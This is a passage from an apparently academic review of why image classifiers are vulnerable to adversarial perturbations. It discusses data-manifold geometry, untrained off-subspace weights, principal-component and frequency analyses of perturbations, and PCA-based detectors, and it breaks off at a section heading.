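Tanay and Griffin's own explanation involves the data manifold. A class boundary can separate the data well where it crosses the manifold but lie close to the data elsewhere, so a short step off the manifold crosses the boundary. They defined two quantities that make this precise for linear classifiers.

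Let i and j be the mean images of the two classes and b the unit vector pointing from i to j. The nearest-centroid classifier assigns each image to the closer mean, so its boundary is perpendicular to b. For any other linear classifier with unit weight vector c, the deviation angle φ is the angle between c and b. To define adversarial strength, reflect the mean i through the classifier's boundary to get its mirror image i′. The strength is

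s = arctan( ‖j − i′‖ / ‖i − i′‖ )

The strength is zero if the reflection of one class mean across the boundary lands on the other, which requires moving an image all the way to the opposite class. It approaches 90° if the mean lies so close to the boundary that its reflection is almost the same image. When the boundary passes midway between the two means, the strength equals the deviation angle.

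In an earlier example, the data lay only along axis 1 of the plane and the classifier used the sign of x₁ + 10x₂. More generally, if the weights are (1, t) and the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the second weight still has no effect on predictions on this data, but it determines the distance from (1, 0) to the boundary, 1/√(1 + t²).

| t | Deviation angle | Distance from (1, 0) to the boundary |
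|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 10 | 84.3° | 0.10 |
| 100 | 89.4° | 0.01 |

The last classifier is a hundred times easier to fool than the first, but all four have the same accuracy, and no test on natural data can distinguish them.

Roughly the same thing happens if the data vary a little along axis 2. With a standard deviation of 0.01 there and t = 10, the second coordinate adds a spread of only 0.1 to the score, so it changes the labels only of points already close to zero on axis 1. An attack of length 0.1, almost all along axis 2, moves the point (1, 0) by ten of the data's standard deviations in that direction. Tanay and Griffin give a similar example with normally distributed data in which one direction has a millionth of the variance of the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the low-variance direction changes the labels of 0.2% of the points.

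The analysis shows that badly tilted boundaries exist, but not that training produces them. To test whether it does, Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on the 3s and 7s with seven strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The deviation angle was about 4° with the strongest penalty and about 83° with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. Below this level, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the weights shifted towards principal components with low variance, which the SVM had begun to use to fit individual training images. Its adversarial perturbations became faint and noisy, like those of deep networks.

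Preprocessing can make the tilt extreme. PCA whitening rescales every principal component to the same variance, so on MNIST it magnified components whose only variance came from rounding errors. An SVM trained on the whitened digits had a test error of 1.5%, but perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could change its labels.

Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of the same overfitting, but their experiments do not test this. Overfitting also cannot explain the tilt of a classifier whose training data lie in an exactly flat subspace, the case with which this section began. The SVM never tilted towards the 145 or so components in which the 3s and 7s have no variance, because an SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of training images and so has no part outside their span.

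### Weights that training never changes

Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2018), in *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence*, argued informally that low-dimensional data leave most weights of a linear classifier unconstrained and therefore essentially random. In the example with weights (1, t), the gradient of the loss with respect to the second weight is proportional to x₂, which is zero for every training point. Gradient descent therefore never changes that weight. It keeps its starting value, which is usually random in deep learning, and the boundary doesn't tilt if that value is zero.

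Melamed and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in a non-linear network. Their network has one hidden layer of h units and computes

f(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x)

with i running from 1 to h. The output f(x) is a single number whose sign is the label. Each coordinate of each weight vector wᵢ starts as a normal random number with variance 1/n, a standard choice, and each output weight uᵢ is 1/√h or −1/√h at random. Training changes only the wᵢ.

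The argument has three steps:

1. For one training example x, the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is some number times x. The number depends on the label, the output and whether unit i is active, meaning that wᵢ · x is positive, but the direction is always that of x. Since x lies in the data subspace, the update does too.
2. The part of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace therefore never changes, no matter how many steps training takes or what labels the data have.
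3. The gradient of f with respect to the input is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active units. Its off-subspace part is a sum of random vectors that training has left alone, and random vectors in many dimensions do not cancel out.

The length of this sum follows from the variances. If a of the h units are active at a point x in the subspace, each of the n − k off-subspace coordinates of the gradient has variance a/(hn), so the expected squared length is a(n − k)/(hn). The first theorem turns this into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − e^(−(n−k)/16),

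‖off-subspace gradient at x‖ ≥ √( a(n − k) / (2hn) )

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 input dimensions, and 216 components explain 95% of the variance in the dataset. For data in a 216-dimensional subspace, with half of the units active, the bound is 0.48 and the typical value is 0.68. The chance that the bound fails is below 10⁻⁷⁷. Lowering k further has little effect, because 93% of the directions are already off the subspace.

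Whether a gradient of 0.68 is dangerous depends on the size of the output. Under the logistic loss, an output of 4.6 corresponds to 99% confidence. If the gradient stayed constant, bringing that output to zero would take a step of about 4.6/0.68 = 6.8 along the off-subspace gradient. Networks usually receive pixels rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. At that scale, a typical image has a length of √3,072, or about 55, and the common L2 limit of 0.5 becomes about 2. The step is about an eighth of the image's length, but more than three times the limit. The unchanged weights alone make the network surprisingly sensitive, but at this size they do not make it as fragile as the networks that attackers fool in practice.

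### A guaranteed change of label

A large gradient at one point does not guarantee that the label changes, since units can switch on or off along the way. The second theorem covers the whole step. Let x be a point in the subspace and a′ the number of active units whose output weight has the opposite sign to f(x). If

n − k ≥ 32(h − 1) · log(h²n)

then, with probability at least 1 − 5(h·e^(−(n−k)/16) + 1/√n), there is a perturbation z perpendicular to the subspace that changes the label of x and satisfies

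‖z‖ ≤ 8√2 · |f(x)| · (h/a′) · √( n/(n − k) )

Melamed and colleagues attack a point with a positive output by adding up the off-subspace parts of all weight vectors, with a plus sign for units that lower the output and a minus sign for those that raise it. Each unit that lowers the output then receives more input, because its own random vector is part of the sum. The other vectors in the sum are nearly perpendicular to it and interfere little, provided that there are many more off-subspace dimensions than hidden units, which is why the theorem has a condition on h. The perturbation is called universal because its direction is the same for every point with a positive output and reversed for every point with a negative one, and only its length depends on the image.

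The width condition is very restrictive. With n = 3,072, k = 216 and natural logarithms, it allows at most eight hidden units, which require 2,730 of the 2,856 off-subspace dimensions. Nine units would require 3,181, which is more than the total number of pixel values, so the limit would still be eight if the data lay on a single line. A hidden layer of 100 units needs about 64,000 off-subspace dimensions. Even for ImageNet-sized images, which have 150,528 values, the theorem covers only about 200 units.

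The guaranteed perturbation is also large at this scale. With eight units, two of them active and opposed to the current label, the bound is 47 times the output and holds with probability at least 91%. For an output of 4.6, the bound exceeds 200, about four times the length of the image. The theorem is informative for much larger inputs, because the bound barely changes as n grows while the length of an image grows like √n. Melamed and colleagues call the width condition a limitation of their proof technique, and the gradient estimate of about 1.5 times the output suggests that the constants are also loose. For networks and images of ordinary size, the argument for adversarial vulnerability relies on the first theorem and on experiments.

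### Changing the starting weights

If unchanged starting weights cause the vulnerability, smaller starting weights should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues proved that when the starting weights have a standard deviation of β per coordinate, the off-subspace gradient is at most β√(2a(n − k)/h), with the same high probability as before. Reducing β from the usual 1/√n to 1/(n√2) lowers this bound to 1/√n or less, which is 0.018 for n = 3,072.

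L2 regularisation has a similar effect. It adds (λ/2) times the sum of squared weights to the loss. The data contribute no gradient to the off-subspace weights, so each training step of size η multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, and T steps multiply them by (1 − ηλ)ᵀ. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, for example, they halve about every 6,900 steps.

The experiments support this, including in networks the theorems do not cover. Melamed and colleagues placed seven points on a line in the plane and trained all layers of a two-layer and a five-layer network. With default settings, the decision boundary passed close to the points in the direction perpendicular to the line. With smaller starting weights or L2 regularisation, it crossed the line almost at a right angle and stayed well away from the points.

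In a larger experiment, Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on two datasets with 784 input coordinates. One dataset contained random points on a sphere within a 28-dimensional subspace, and the other contained MNIST digits projected onto their top 32 principal components. They divided the first layer's starting weights by increasing factors and measured how far an attack had to move each of 200 points to change its predicted label. With smaller starting weights, attacks perpendicular to the subspace and unrestricted attacks needed larger perturbations, while attacks within the subspace needed perturbations of almost the same size.

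This result supports the claim that the classifier errs because inputs leave the data manifold, and it does so better than measuring the directions of perturbations would. The experiment changes the off-subspace weights without changing the data, and it affects only the attacks that the theory predicts it should. However, projecting the digits made the data exactly flat, and it is not clear that the result carries over to digits or photographs that do not lie exactly in a flat subspace.

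### Training to convergence

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, objected that the effect disappears if training continues long enough. Under the logistic loss, the weights keep growing even after the network classifies every training point correctly. In the limit, the network's weights divided by their total length are a combination of the training data, with no off-subspace part. The random weights remain but become negligible relative to the trained ones. In the two-dimensional example, if the second weight stays at 0.5 while the first grows from 0.5 to 5, t falls from 1 to 0.1.

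The objection is correct, but training may stop far short of the limit. Melamed and colleagues point out that the gradient of the loss decays exponentially as the output grows, so training effectively stops while the outputs are still moderate. Haldar and colleagues accept that the starting weights matter in practice but deny that they are the main reason for off-manifold attacks.

Their alternative uses data that are only piecewise flat. The points form clusters that share k main directions, but each cluster has a small random offset out of the common subspace. Because the offsets differ between clusters, they help to identify the label. Training then builds up the off-subspace weights instead of leaving them at their starting values, and an attacker can exploit these weights. In simulations with such data, smaller starting weights or L2 regularisation improved robustness only slightly.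 Melamed and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since their data had no informative offsets.

Haldar and colleagues proved upper bounds on the size of the smallest successful perturbation for two-layer networks trained to convergence. As the codimension n − k grows, the bound for off-manifold perturbations falls to zero in the L∞ norm but levels off in the L2 norm. Much of the L∞ result therefore comes from spreading a perturbation of similar L2 length over more and more pixels. In the L2 norm, on-manifold perturbations end up about equally small or slightly smaller, so the theory does not show that off-manifold directions are more dangerous under that norm.

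To test the role of dimension on images, Haldar and colleagues added grey borders to MNIST digits, which raises n without adding information. As the borders widened, the L2 norm of the perturbation needed to fool a convolutional network fell and then levelled off. This agrees with their theorem, but a border that is identical in every image contains no cluster offsets, so the experiment does not show that the offsets are responsible. They also trained a deep network to tell dogs from churches at resolutions of 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. Estimates of the intrinsic dimension barely changed, but robust accuracy under L∞ attacks fell as resolution rose. Tanay and Griffin had found no such effect when they enlarged digits for an SVM. One possible reason, which neither experiment was designed to test, is that an SVM's weights are combinations of training images, while those of a deep network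 need not be, so extra pixels give the deep network more room for weights unrelated to the images.

### When the remaining variance is small but not zero

Real images vary outside any subspace that PCA selects, so the theorems on unchanged weights do not apply to them. Even a small variance gives the off-subspace weights a gradient, and with enough training they will move away from their starting values. The important questions are how long this takes and what values the weights reach.

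He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, worked out both for linear models whose inputs have a small standard deviation σ in every off-subspace direction, unrelated to the target. The time that gradient descent needs to settle the off-subspace weights is proportional to 1/σ². After N training examples, the final weights have a length of at most

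C / (σ√N)

where C is a constant that depends on the data and the target. The factor 1/√N is the size of the chance correlations between the off-subspace noise and the target. Dividing by σ reflects the fact that a coordinate with small values needs a large weight to have any influence. The two results pull in opposite directions. A smaller σ means that the random starting weights last longer, but also that the weights that eventually replace them can be larger. These larger weights are the overfitting that Tanay and Griffin observed in their SVMs.

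A rough estimate suggests that the exactly flat case is a reasonable model of the smallest components of CIFAR-10, but not of everything outside a 216-dimensional subspace. The components beyond the first 216 have an average variance of about 0.0034. If the first component has a quarter of the total variance of 192, or 48, the step size has to be around 1/48, because gradient descent becomes unstable when its steps are too large for the direction with the most variance. In a linear model, the weight along a typical off-subspace component then needs about 48/0.0034, or 14,000, steps to cover most of the distance to its final value. A common training run of 200 passes through the data in batches of 128 takes 78,000 steps, which is enough. Components with a hundredth of the average variance would need 1.4 million steps, so their weights would stay close to where they started.

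The formula from He and colleagues suggests a remedy, which is to add artificial noise in the off-subspace directions so that σ is no longer small. This sacrifices some accuracy on natural data. On a curved manifold, noise in all directions can also move a point to where a different label is correct. ReLU networks, whose units work like those in Melamed and colleagues' network, needed many more examples than linear ones. An early result is consistent with this. When Goodfellow and colleagues added random noise of ±ε to every pixel during training, with ε as large as in the attack, the error on adversarial digits fell only from 89.4% to 86.2%.

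### Slow learning of useful directions

The low-variance directions are pure noise in He and colleagues' model, but in other cases they can contain information that a classifier needs. Slow learning in those directions then does a different kind of damage. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the task of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of the animals, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. The presence of a beak varies little, but it distinguishes the animals that wing length doesn't. In the paper's terms, wing length is the on-manifold direction and the beak is the off-manifold one. The classes are inseparable on the manifold because their wing lengths overlap.

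They analysed logistic regression and two-layer linear networks on data of this type. The weights for the high-variance features converge quickly, while the convergence time for the low-variance ones grows with (σ∥/σ⊥)², the ratio of the variances on and off the manifold. This makes the optimisation problem ill-conditioned. The loss falls quickly to the lowest level achievable with wing length alone, then very slowly. A classifier can therefore label all the data correctly while its boundary still passes close to many points. If the classes do not overlap on the manifold, the weights that converge quickly are enough to separate them, and the problem does not arise.

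This account implies the opposite remedy to Tanay and Griffin's. They found that the SVM put too much weight on low-variance directions, and they recommended a stronger penalty on the weights. In the bird example, the classifier puts too little weight on a low-variance direction and needs more training. Which fault a real network has depends on whether the low-variance components of its data help to predict the label, and neither theory predicts whether they do.

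Haldar and colleagues tested their prediction by training convolutional networks for much longer than usual. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the training loss was close to zero after about 10 passes through the data, but robust accuracy kept rising over 1,000 passes. It rose faster with a second-order optimiser, which takes larger steps in directions of low curvature, and reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST under L∞ attacks of size 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a network trained for 4,000 passes with an ordinary optimiser reached about 60% at the usual limit of 8/255. They compare this with 0% for ordinary training and 47% for adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. Robust accuracy did not improve in networks with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals between layers.

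These numbers are remarkable, but they may overstate the classifiers' robustness. Haldar and colleagues measured robustness with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly follows the gradient of the loss. After thousands of training passes, the loss on most images is almost zero, and its gradient can become too small for the computer to represent accurately. The attack would then fail even if adversarial examples were close by. An attack on the differences between class scores would be a better test, because these differences do not flatten out in this way. The rise in measured robustness is consistent with both the theory of slow convergence and a gradual weakening of the attack.

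### Curved data

The theorems of Melamed and colleagues require a direction perpendicular to every training point, because only then does a weight receive no gradient. They therefore depend on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing all the data, which can be far higher than the intrinsic dimension. For example, the points of the Ferris wheel span the whole plane, and the curve (sin t, sin 2t, …, sin 100t) spans all 100 dimensions, so gradient descent can change every weight in both cases. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 very probably span all 3,072 dimensions. If so, k = n in the first theorem, and its lower bound on the off-subspace gradient is zero.

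On a curved manifold, a direction that is normal at one point is usually tangent, or partly tangent, at another. Training on images elsewhere on the manifold therefore sets the weights that determine how the classifier responds to an off-manifold step at a given image. These weights are neither random nor chosen to keep the classifier stable at that image. Melamed and colleagues pose as an open problem when such a network has small adversarial perturbations perpendicular to the tangent space. Haldar and colleagues' clusters partly approximate a curved manifold, since each has its own offset, but they all share the same tangent directions. Their proofs therefore don't cover curvature, where the tangent space changes direction from point to point.

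## Where perturbations fall among the principal components

According to the theory for flat data, a network can respond too strongly to changes in directions along which the data hardly vary. If this also happens with real photographs, adversarial perturbations should lie mainly along the late principal components, the ones with the smallest eigenvalues. One can test this by attacking a trained network and measuring how much of each perturbation lies along each component. Published results disagree, partly because some researchers measure perturbations in pixel values and others in multiples of the natural variation along each component.

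### A detector based on whitening

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, used natural variation as the unit. They applied PCA whitening, which rescales an image's coefficient on each principal component uᵢ to a variance of 1:

zᵢ = uᵢ · (x − x̄) / √λᵢ

The late coefficients were consistently more spread out in adversarial images than in natural ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel built a detector that uses only the variance of the late coefficients within one image. They used the coefficients from the 700th of 784 onwards for MNIST, from the 2,500th of 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and from the 10,000th of 12,288 for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

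They tested the detector on the one-step sign attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, with a step of 10/255, and on an iterative attack with steps of 1/255 and a penalty on the L2 norm. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher value than a random clean one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

| Dataset | One-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
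| MNIST | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 92.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100% | 92.4% |

Whitening makes these scores hard to interpret, although they appear to strongly support the off-manifold account. A perturbation δ changes the ith whitened coefficient by uᵢ · δ / √λᵢ, so a large change can result from either a large movement along the component or a small natural variance. Suppose a perturbation moves an image by 0.05 along a component with standard deviation 5, and by 0.02 along one with standard deviation 0.01. About 86% of its squared length is on the high-variance component. But the whitened coefficients change by 0.01 and 2, so only the movement along the low-variance component is noticeable.

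Random pixel noise has the same effect. Its expected squared length along every component is ‖δ‖²/n. Whitening divides this by λᵢ, and the result, ‖δ‖²/(nλᵢ), grows as λᵢ shrinks, so the detector would respond to this noise too. The detector's success means that adversarial images have late coefficients that are unusual for photographs. It does not establish where most of the perturbation lies, or whether an attack uses the late components more than noise would.

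### The blank borders of MNIST

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-examined ten published detectors, including Hendrycks and Gimpel's. They attacked an MNIST network with a stronger method that searches for the smallest successful L2 perturbation, then compared the average absolute value of each principal component coefficient in natural and adversarial digits. They found no difference in the early components but a substantial difference in the late components, as Hendrycks and Gimpel had.

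The difference came from the edges of the images. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 components consist mostly of these pixels and together contribute less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, yet they supply 74 of the 85 coefficients that the detector uses. An attack that turns a border pixel slightly grey moves the digit in a direction with practically no natural variation. If a component has a variance of 10⁻³⁰, a step of 0.01 along it is ten trillion standard deviations. This explains why every one-step adversarial digit in Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper had a late-coefficient variance more than 10 billion standard deviations from the natural mean.

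Carlini and Wagner call the effect an artefact of MNIST, and a general detector could not rely on it. But because of the border pixels, the MNIST data do lie in an exactly flat subspace, as in the theorems of Melamed and colleagues. Photographs have no such pixels, and on CIFAR-10 Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images.

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUROC of at least 92.8% on the same dataset. The size of the perturbations probably explains much of the conflict. A step of 10/255 on every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of about 2.2. An iterative attack with the same settings as theirs had an average norm of 0.43 elsewhere in their paper, and Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a norm of only about 0.17 against an undefended network. A perturbation's contribution to the variance in the late components grows with the square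 of its norm. If all three attacks' perturbations were spread over the components in the same way, Carlini and Wagner's would leave a signal about 6 times weaker than the iterative attack's and 165 times weaker than the one-step attack's. This comparison is rough because the three experiments used different networks.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to produce adversarial images with normal late coefficients. They found none for MNIST and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images they tried. But Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker who knows about the detector can evade it. Adversarial images made without regard to the detector therefore commonly have unusual late coefficients, but an image can fool the classifier without them.

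A later detector revived the idea with better results on photographs. Cheng, Hussein and colleagues (2022), in *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection*, trained an anomaly detector on clean images only, using their coefficients on the components with the smallest eigenvalues. They justified the choice with a bound. If the perturbation is independent of the image, the variance along component i after an attack is at most

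λᵢ + ‖δ‖²

so the ratio to the natural variance is at most 1 + ‖δ‖²/λᵢ, and small eigenvalues leave the most room for a visible change. On CIFAR-10, the late components alone gave an AUROC of 88.5% over eight attacks. A detector that used the top 32 components scored 50%, no better than guessing. Most of the attacks were much larger than Carlini and Wagner's, with limits such as 8/255 in the L∞ norm or 1 in the L2 norm.

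Cheng and colleagues also compared adversarial perturbations with random noise. A perturbation can reach their bound only if it lies entirely along one component, whereas random noise has an expected 1/3,072 of its squared length there. On the last component of CIFAR-10, one-step adversarial perturbations came much closer to the bound than normally distributed or uniform noise did. At least for this attack and component, the perturbation lies disproportionately along a low-variance direction, but one component out of 3,072 may not be typical of the rest.

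### The share of a perturbation on each component

In the doctoral thesis *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) measured perturbations along every component without whitening them. The networks came from four image tasks: CIFAR-10, an augmented version of CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 (a larger dataset in the same format) and SVHN (house numbers). For each task, Mouton took the networks with the best, median and worst test accuracy and attacked each on 10,000 images with a version of DeepFool. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier by a linear one and steps towards the nearest decision boundary.

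The calculation has three steps:

1. For image xᵢ and the boundary point x̂ᵢ found by the attack, take the absolute movement along each component uⱼ, which is βᵢⱼ = |uⱼ · (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)|.
2. Divide the βᵢⱼ of each image by the largest among them, so that images needing large perturbations do not dominate.
3. Add up over images and divide by the total over all components:

shareⱼ = Σᵢ βᵢⱼ / Σₗ Σᵢ βᵢₗ

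Mouton then ranked the components by eigenvalue and divided them into three groups. The top components, which hold 70% of the variance, carried roughly 1% of the perturbation or less. The lowest components, which hold the last 1% of the variance, generally carried between 40% and 80%, depending on the task and network. The middle components, which hold the remaining 29% of the variance, carried most of the rest and had the largest individual shares. Some of them had much larger shares than their neighbours.

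The three networks for each task usually produced similar distributions, although the worst network deviated somewhat in three of the four tasks. Mouton suggests that this similarity fits the well-known fact that a perturbation made for one network often fools another. The small share on the top components also counts against the idea, which Mouton attributes to a lecture by Goodfellow, that perturbations point towards the centre of another class, because such a movement would probably follow high-variance directions.

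### Comparison with chance

Mouton concludes that the results support the off-manifold account, provided that the principal components approximate the manifold well. Having 99% of a perturbation outside the top components is less decisive than it sounds, because the top components are a tiny fraction of all components. For a random perturbation, every βᵢⱼ has the same expected value, so a group's expected share of the perturbation equals its share of the components. The random-direction baseline therefore applies to Mouton's formula, although the formula adds absolute values instead of squares.

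Mouton marks the boundaries between the groups on graphs and does not list the counts. For CIFAR-10, roughly 14 components reach 70% of the variance and roughly 660 reach 99%, on either side of the 98 and 216 that Melamed and colleagues needed for 90% and 95%. The comparison then looks like this, with Mouton's ranges for all four tasks in the last column:

| Group | Components (CIFAR-10, approximate) | Share expected by chance | Share of the perturbation |
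|---|---|---|---|
| Top, 70% of variance | 14 | 0.5% | about 1% or less |
| Middle, 29% of variance | 646 | 21% | about 20–60% |
| Lowest, 1% of variance | 2,412 | 79% | 40–80% |

The top components carry little of the perturbation mainly because there are few of them. Their share of "about 1% or less" could be above or below the 0.5% expected by chance, so it is not evidence that attacks avoid high-variance directions. The lowest components carry about as much as expected by chance or less, and the middle components carry about as much as expected or more.

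This conclusion does not depend on the exact counts. The average share over all components is 1/n. The middle components each have a larger share than the top or lowest ones, so their average must be above 1/n. The top group is too small to offset this excess, so the lowest components must average below 1/n.

Using absolute values also makes the lowest group look more important than squared length would. If the middle group has 60% of the total movement and the lowest group 40%, spread evenly within each, the perturbation moves about 5.6 times as far along a middle component as along a lowest one. Squaring increases this ratio to about 31, and the lowest group's share of the squared length falls to 11%, compared with 79% expected by chance.

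If the flat manifold has 14 dimensions, about 99% of the perturbation is off-manifold, compared with 99.5% of random noise. If it has 660 dimensions, between about 20% and 60% of the perturbation is on-manifold, compared with 21% of random noise. Neither choice supports the claim that adversarial perturbations lie outside a flat approximation of the data more than random ones do, and with 660 dimensions they generally seem to lie outside it less.

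These perturbations also don't have to be large compared with the natural variation along each component. With a total variance of 192, as in the earlier estimate for CIFAR-10, the middle components have an average standard deviation of about 0.29 and the lowest ones about 0.028. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over the middle group moves the image by 0.02 along each component, or 7% of a standard deviation. Spread over the lowest group, it moves the image by 0.01 along each, or 36% of a standard deviation. Real perturbations are uneven, with much larger movements along some components than others, and the last few hundred components vary much less than the average of their group, which is why detectors use those components. But a typical coefficient of the adversarial image remains well within its ordinary range.

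### Why the middle components stand out

A simple argument about linear classifiers predicts that perturbations peak in the middle components. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) starts from the fact that low-variance components need large weights to have much influence, as in He and colleagues' linear models. The influence of component j on the score is about |wⱼ| · √λⱼ, where wⱼ is its weight and λⱼ its variance, so for a given influence the weight is proportional to 1/√λⱼ. The smallest L2 perturbation that fools a linear classifier is parallel to the weight vector, so it exploits the large weights on low-variance components. The paper therefore argues for discarding those components.

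A component's share of the perturbation depends on how much the component helps to predict the label as well as on its variance, so the share need not keep growing as the variance falls. In the linear classifiers that the paper examines, the first component is by far the most useful, since it nearly lines up with the difference between the class means. Many low-variance components contain little that helps a classifier.

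Consider three components with standard deviations of 5, 0.3 and 0.01, and suppose that their influences on the score are 1, 0.5 and 0.001:

| Standard deviation | Influence | Weight | Share of the perturbation's squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 98.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.4% |

The middle component has half the influence of the top one but receives almost all of the perturbation. This classifier can be vulnerable solely because it uses real information carried by small pixel differences, even if it has no faulty off-manifold weights.

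Deep networks are not linear, and Mouton's measurements cannot show whether the middle components carry useful information or noise that the networks have fitted. The measurements do limit how much of the vulnerability can come from random starting weights that training never changes. If these weights caused most of it, the perturbations should spread evenly over the low-variance components, and the middle group should not stand out. The weights may still contribute to the long, flat low-variance end of the distribution.

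### Distance to the boundary along the top components

Mouton had looked at the principal components for another reason, which was to study how margins relate to generalisation. The margin of an image is its distance to the nearest decision boundary, which is also the length of its smallest adversarial perturbation. One might expect networks with large margins to classify new images better. A public benchmark tests such ideas on collections of trained networks. Each entry is a measure, computed from the weights and training data alone, that is meant to predict how well each network generalises. The score is based on how much information the measure shares with the generalisation gap after accounting for known differences in training settings.

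Ordinary margins did badly, with an average score of 5.70 over eight tasks. Mouton then restricted the search for the boundary to the subspace of the top three to eight principal components, with the number chosen for each dataset. These constrained margins scored 28.13, compared with 16.66 for margins measured at the network's first hidden layer.

The improvement depends on using the top components. On two of the tasks, Mouton repeated the measurement with successive blocks of ten components. The first block predicted accuracy much better than ten components chosen at random, and later blocks did much worse than the first. Enlarging the subspace also reduced predictive power until it matched that of ordinary margins.

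The nearest boundary point in the full space looks identical to the original photograph, but the nearest one within the top components is visibly different. Parts of CIFAR-10 photographs turn black or change colour, and some Fashion-MNIST garments gain faint sleeves as their label changes to "pullover" or "shirt".

This result is better evidence for the off-manifold account than the distribution of shares is. A network's accuracy on natural images is closely related to how far images are from the decision boundary along the directions in which they vary most, and only weakly related to how far they are from it in the most vulnerable direction. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate but have very different adversarial margins, as the tilted linear boundaries of Tanay and Griffin did. The result is weaker evidence about why the most vulnerable direction is vulnerable.

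It also has an exception in one set of CINIC-10 networks without batch normalisation, where constrained margins scored 4.80 and ordinary margins 13.16. On a nearly identical set, which differed mainly in using batch normalisation, constrained margins scored 21.41 and ordinary margins 17.40. Mouton could not determine why this difference matters.

Mouton gives an example in which the method must fail. Two classes differ only in their first coordinate, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and every other coordinate is random noise. The correct boundary is halfway between the classes, at distance 1 from every point. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the first coordinate has the most variance, and the constrained margin is also 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the top component points along the noise. Moving a point in that direction barely brings it closer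 to the boundary, so the constrained margin becomes very large, although the classes are as far apart as before. The high-variance directions then don't separate the classes, and a perturbation along the one that does looks off-manifold.

Mouton argues that natural image datasets do not typically behave like this, since constrained margins generally work well on them. That supports the usefulness of the top components, but the others may also contain useful information, and research on spatial frequencies provides direct evidence that they do.

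### Principal components as spatial frequencies

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Waves of low spatial frequency describe broad areas of light and dark, and waves of high frequency describe edges and fine texture. The principal components of images resemble these waves. If the covariance of two pixels depended only on the offset between them, and images wrapped around at the edges, the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix would be exactly these waves, and each eigenvalue would be the average power at that frequency. Real images meet these conditions only roughly, but *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez et al., 2020) notes that the discrete cosine transform, the set of waves used in JPEG compression, approximates PCA on images well. Natural images have most of their power at low frequencies, so the top components are mostly low-frequency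 patterns and the late ones are mostly high-frequency patterns.

The question about late components therefore resembles an older one, whether adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) answers that they are. It measured the relative change in each cosine coefficient for 200 CIFAR-10 images and found that all the attacks it tried changed mostly middle and high frequencies. But a relative change divides the perturbation by the natural size of the coefficient, just as whitening does. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) also measures the change in each frequency's amplitude as a percentage. Both measures would make a perturbation of equal size at every frequency look concentrated at high frequencies.

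Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured the perturbations without this division. For a normally trained network, the perturbations were spread uniformly across frequencies, like random pixel noise, and so had more high-frequency content than natural images. After adversarial training, they moved towards low frequencies and resembled natural images. Similarly, among the principal components, perturbations look extreme relative to photographs but much less so relative to noise.

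Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, calculated how strongly a network's loss responds to each frequency. Standard networks were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, middle ones on ImageNet and low ones on SVHN, and adversarial perturbations closely followed these sensitivities. The CIFAR-10 result needs a correction for chance because they added up the power in rings around the zero frequency. A ring of radius 16 contains about four times as many waves as one of radius 4, so pure noise would also seem to favour high frequencies. The low-frequency peak on SVHN is clearly different from noise. It also fits Mouton's finding that two of the three SVHN networks had perturbations centred on higher-variance components than in the other tasks.

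Other studies also find that no frequency range is typical of adversarial perturbations in general. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) found that their spectrum differs between datasets and architectures. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) call it a common misconception that these perturbations are high-frequency noise, and report a marked contrast between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-derived datasets. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports the same contrast, with a standard ImageNet network relying less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart.

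### Which frequencies cause the errors

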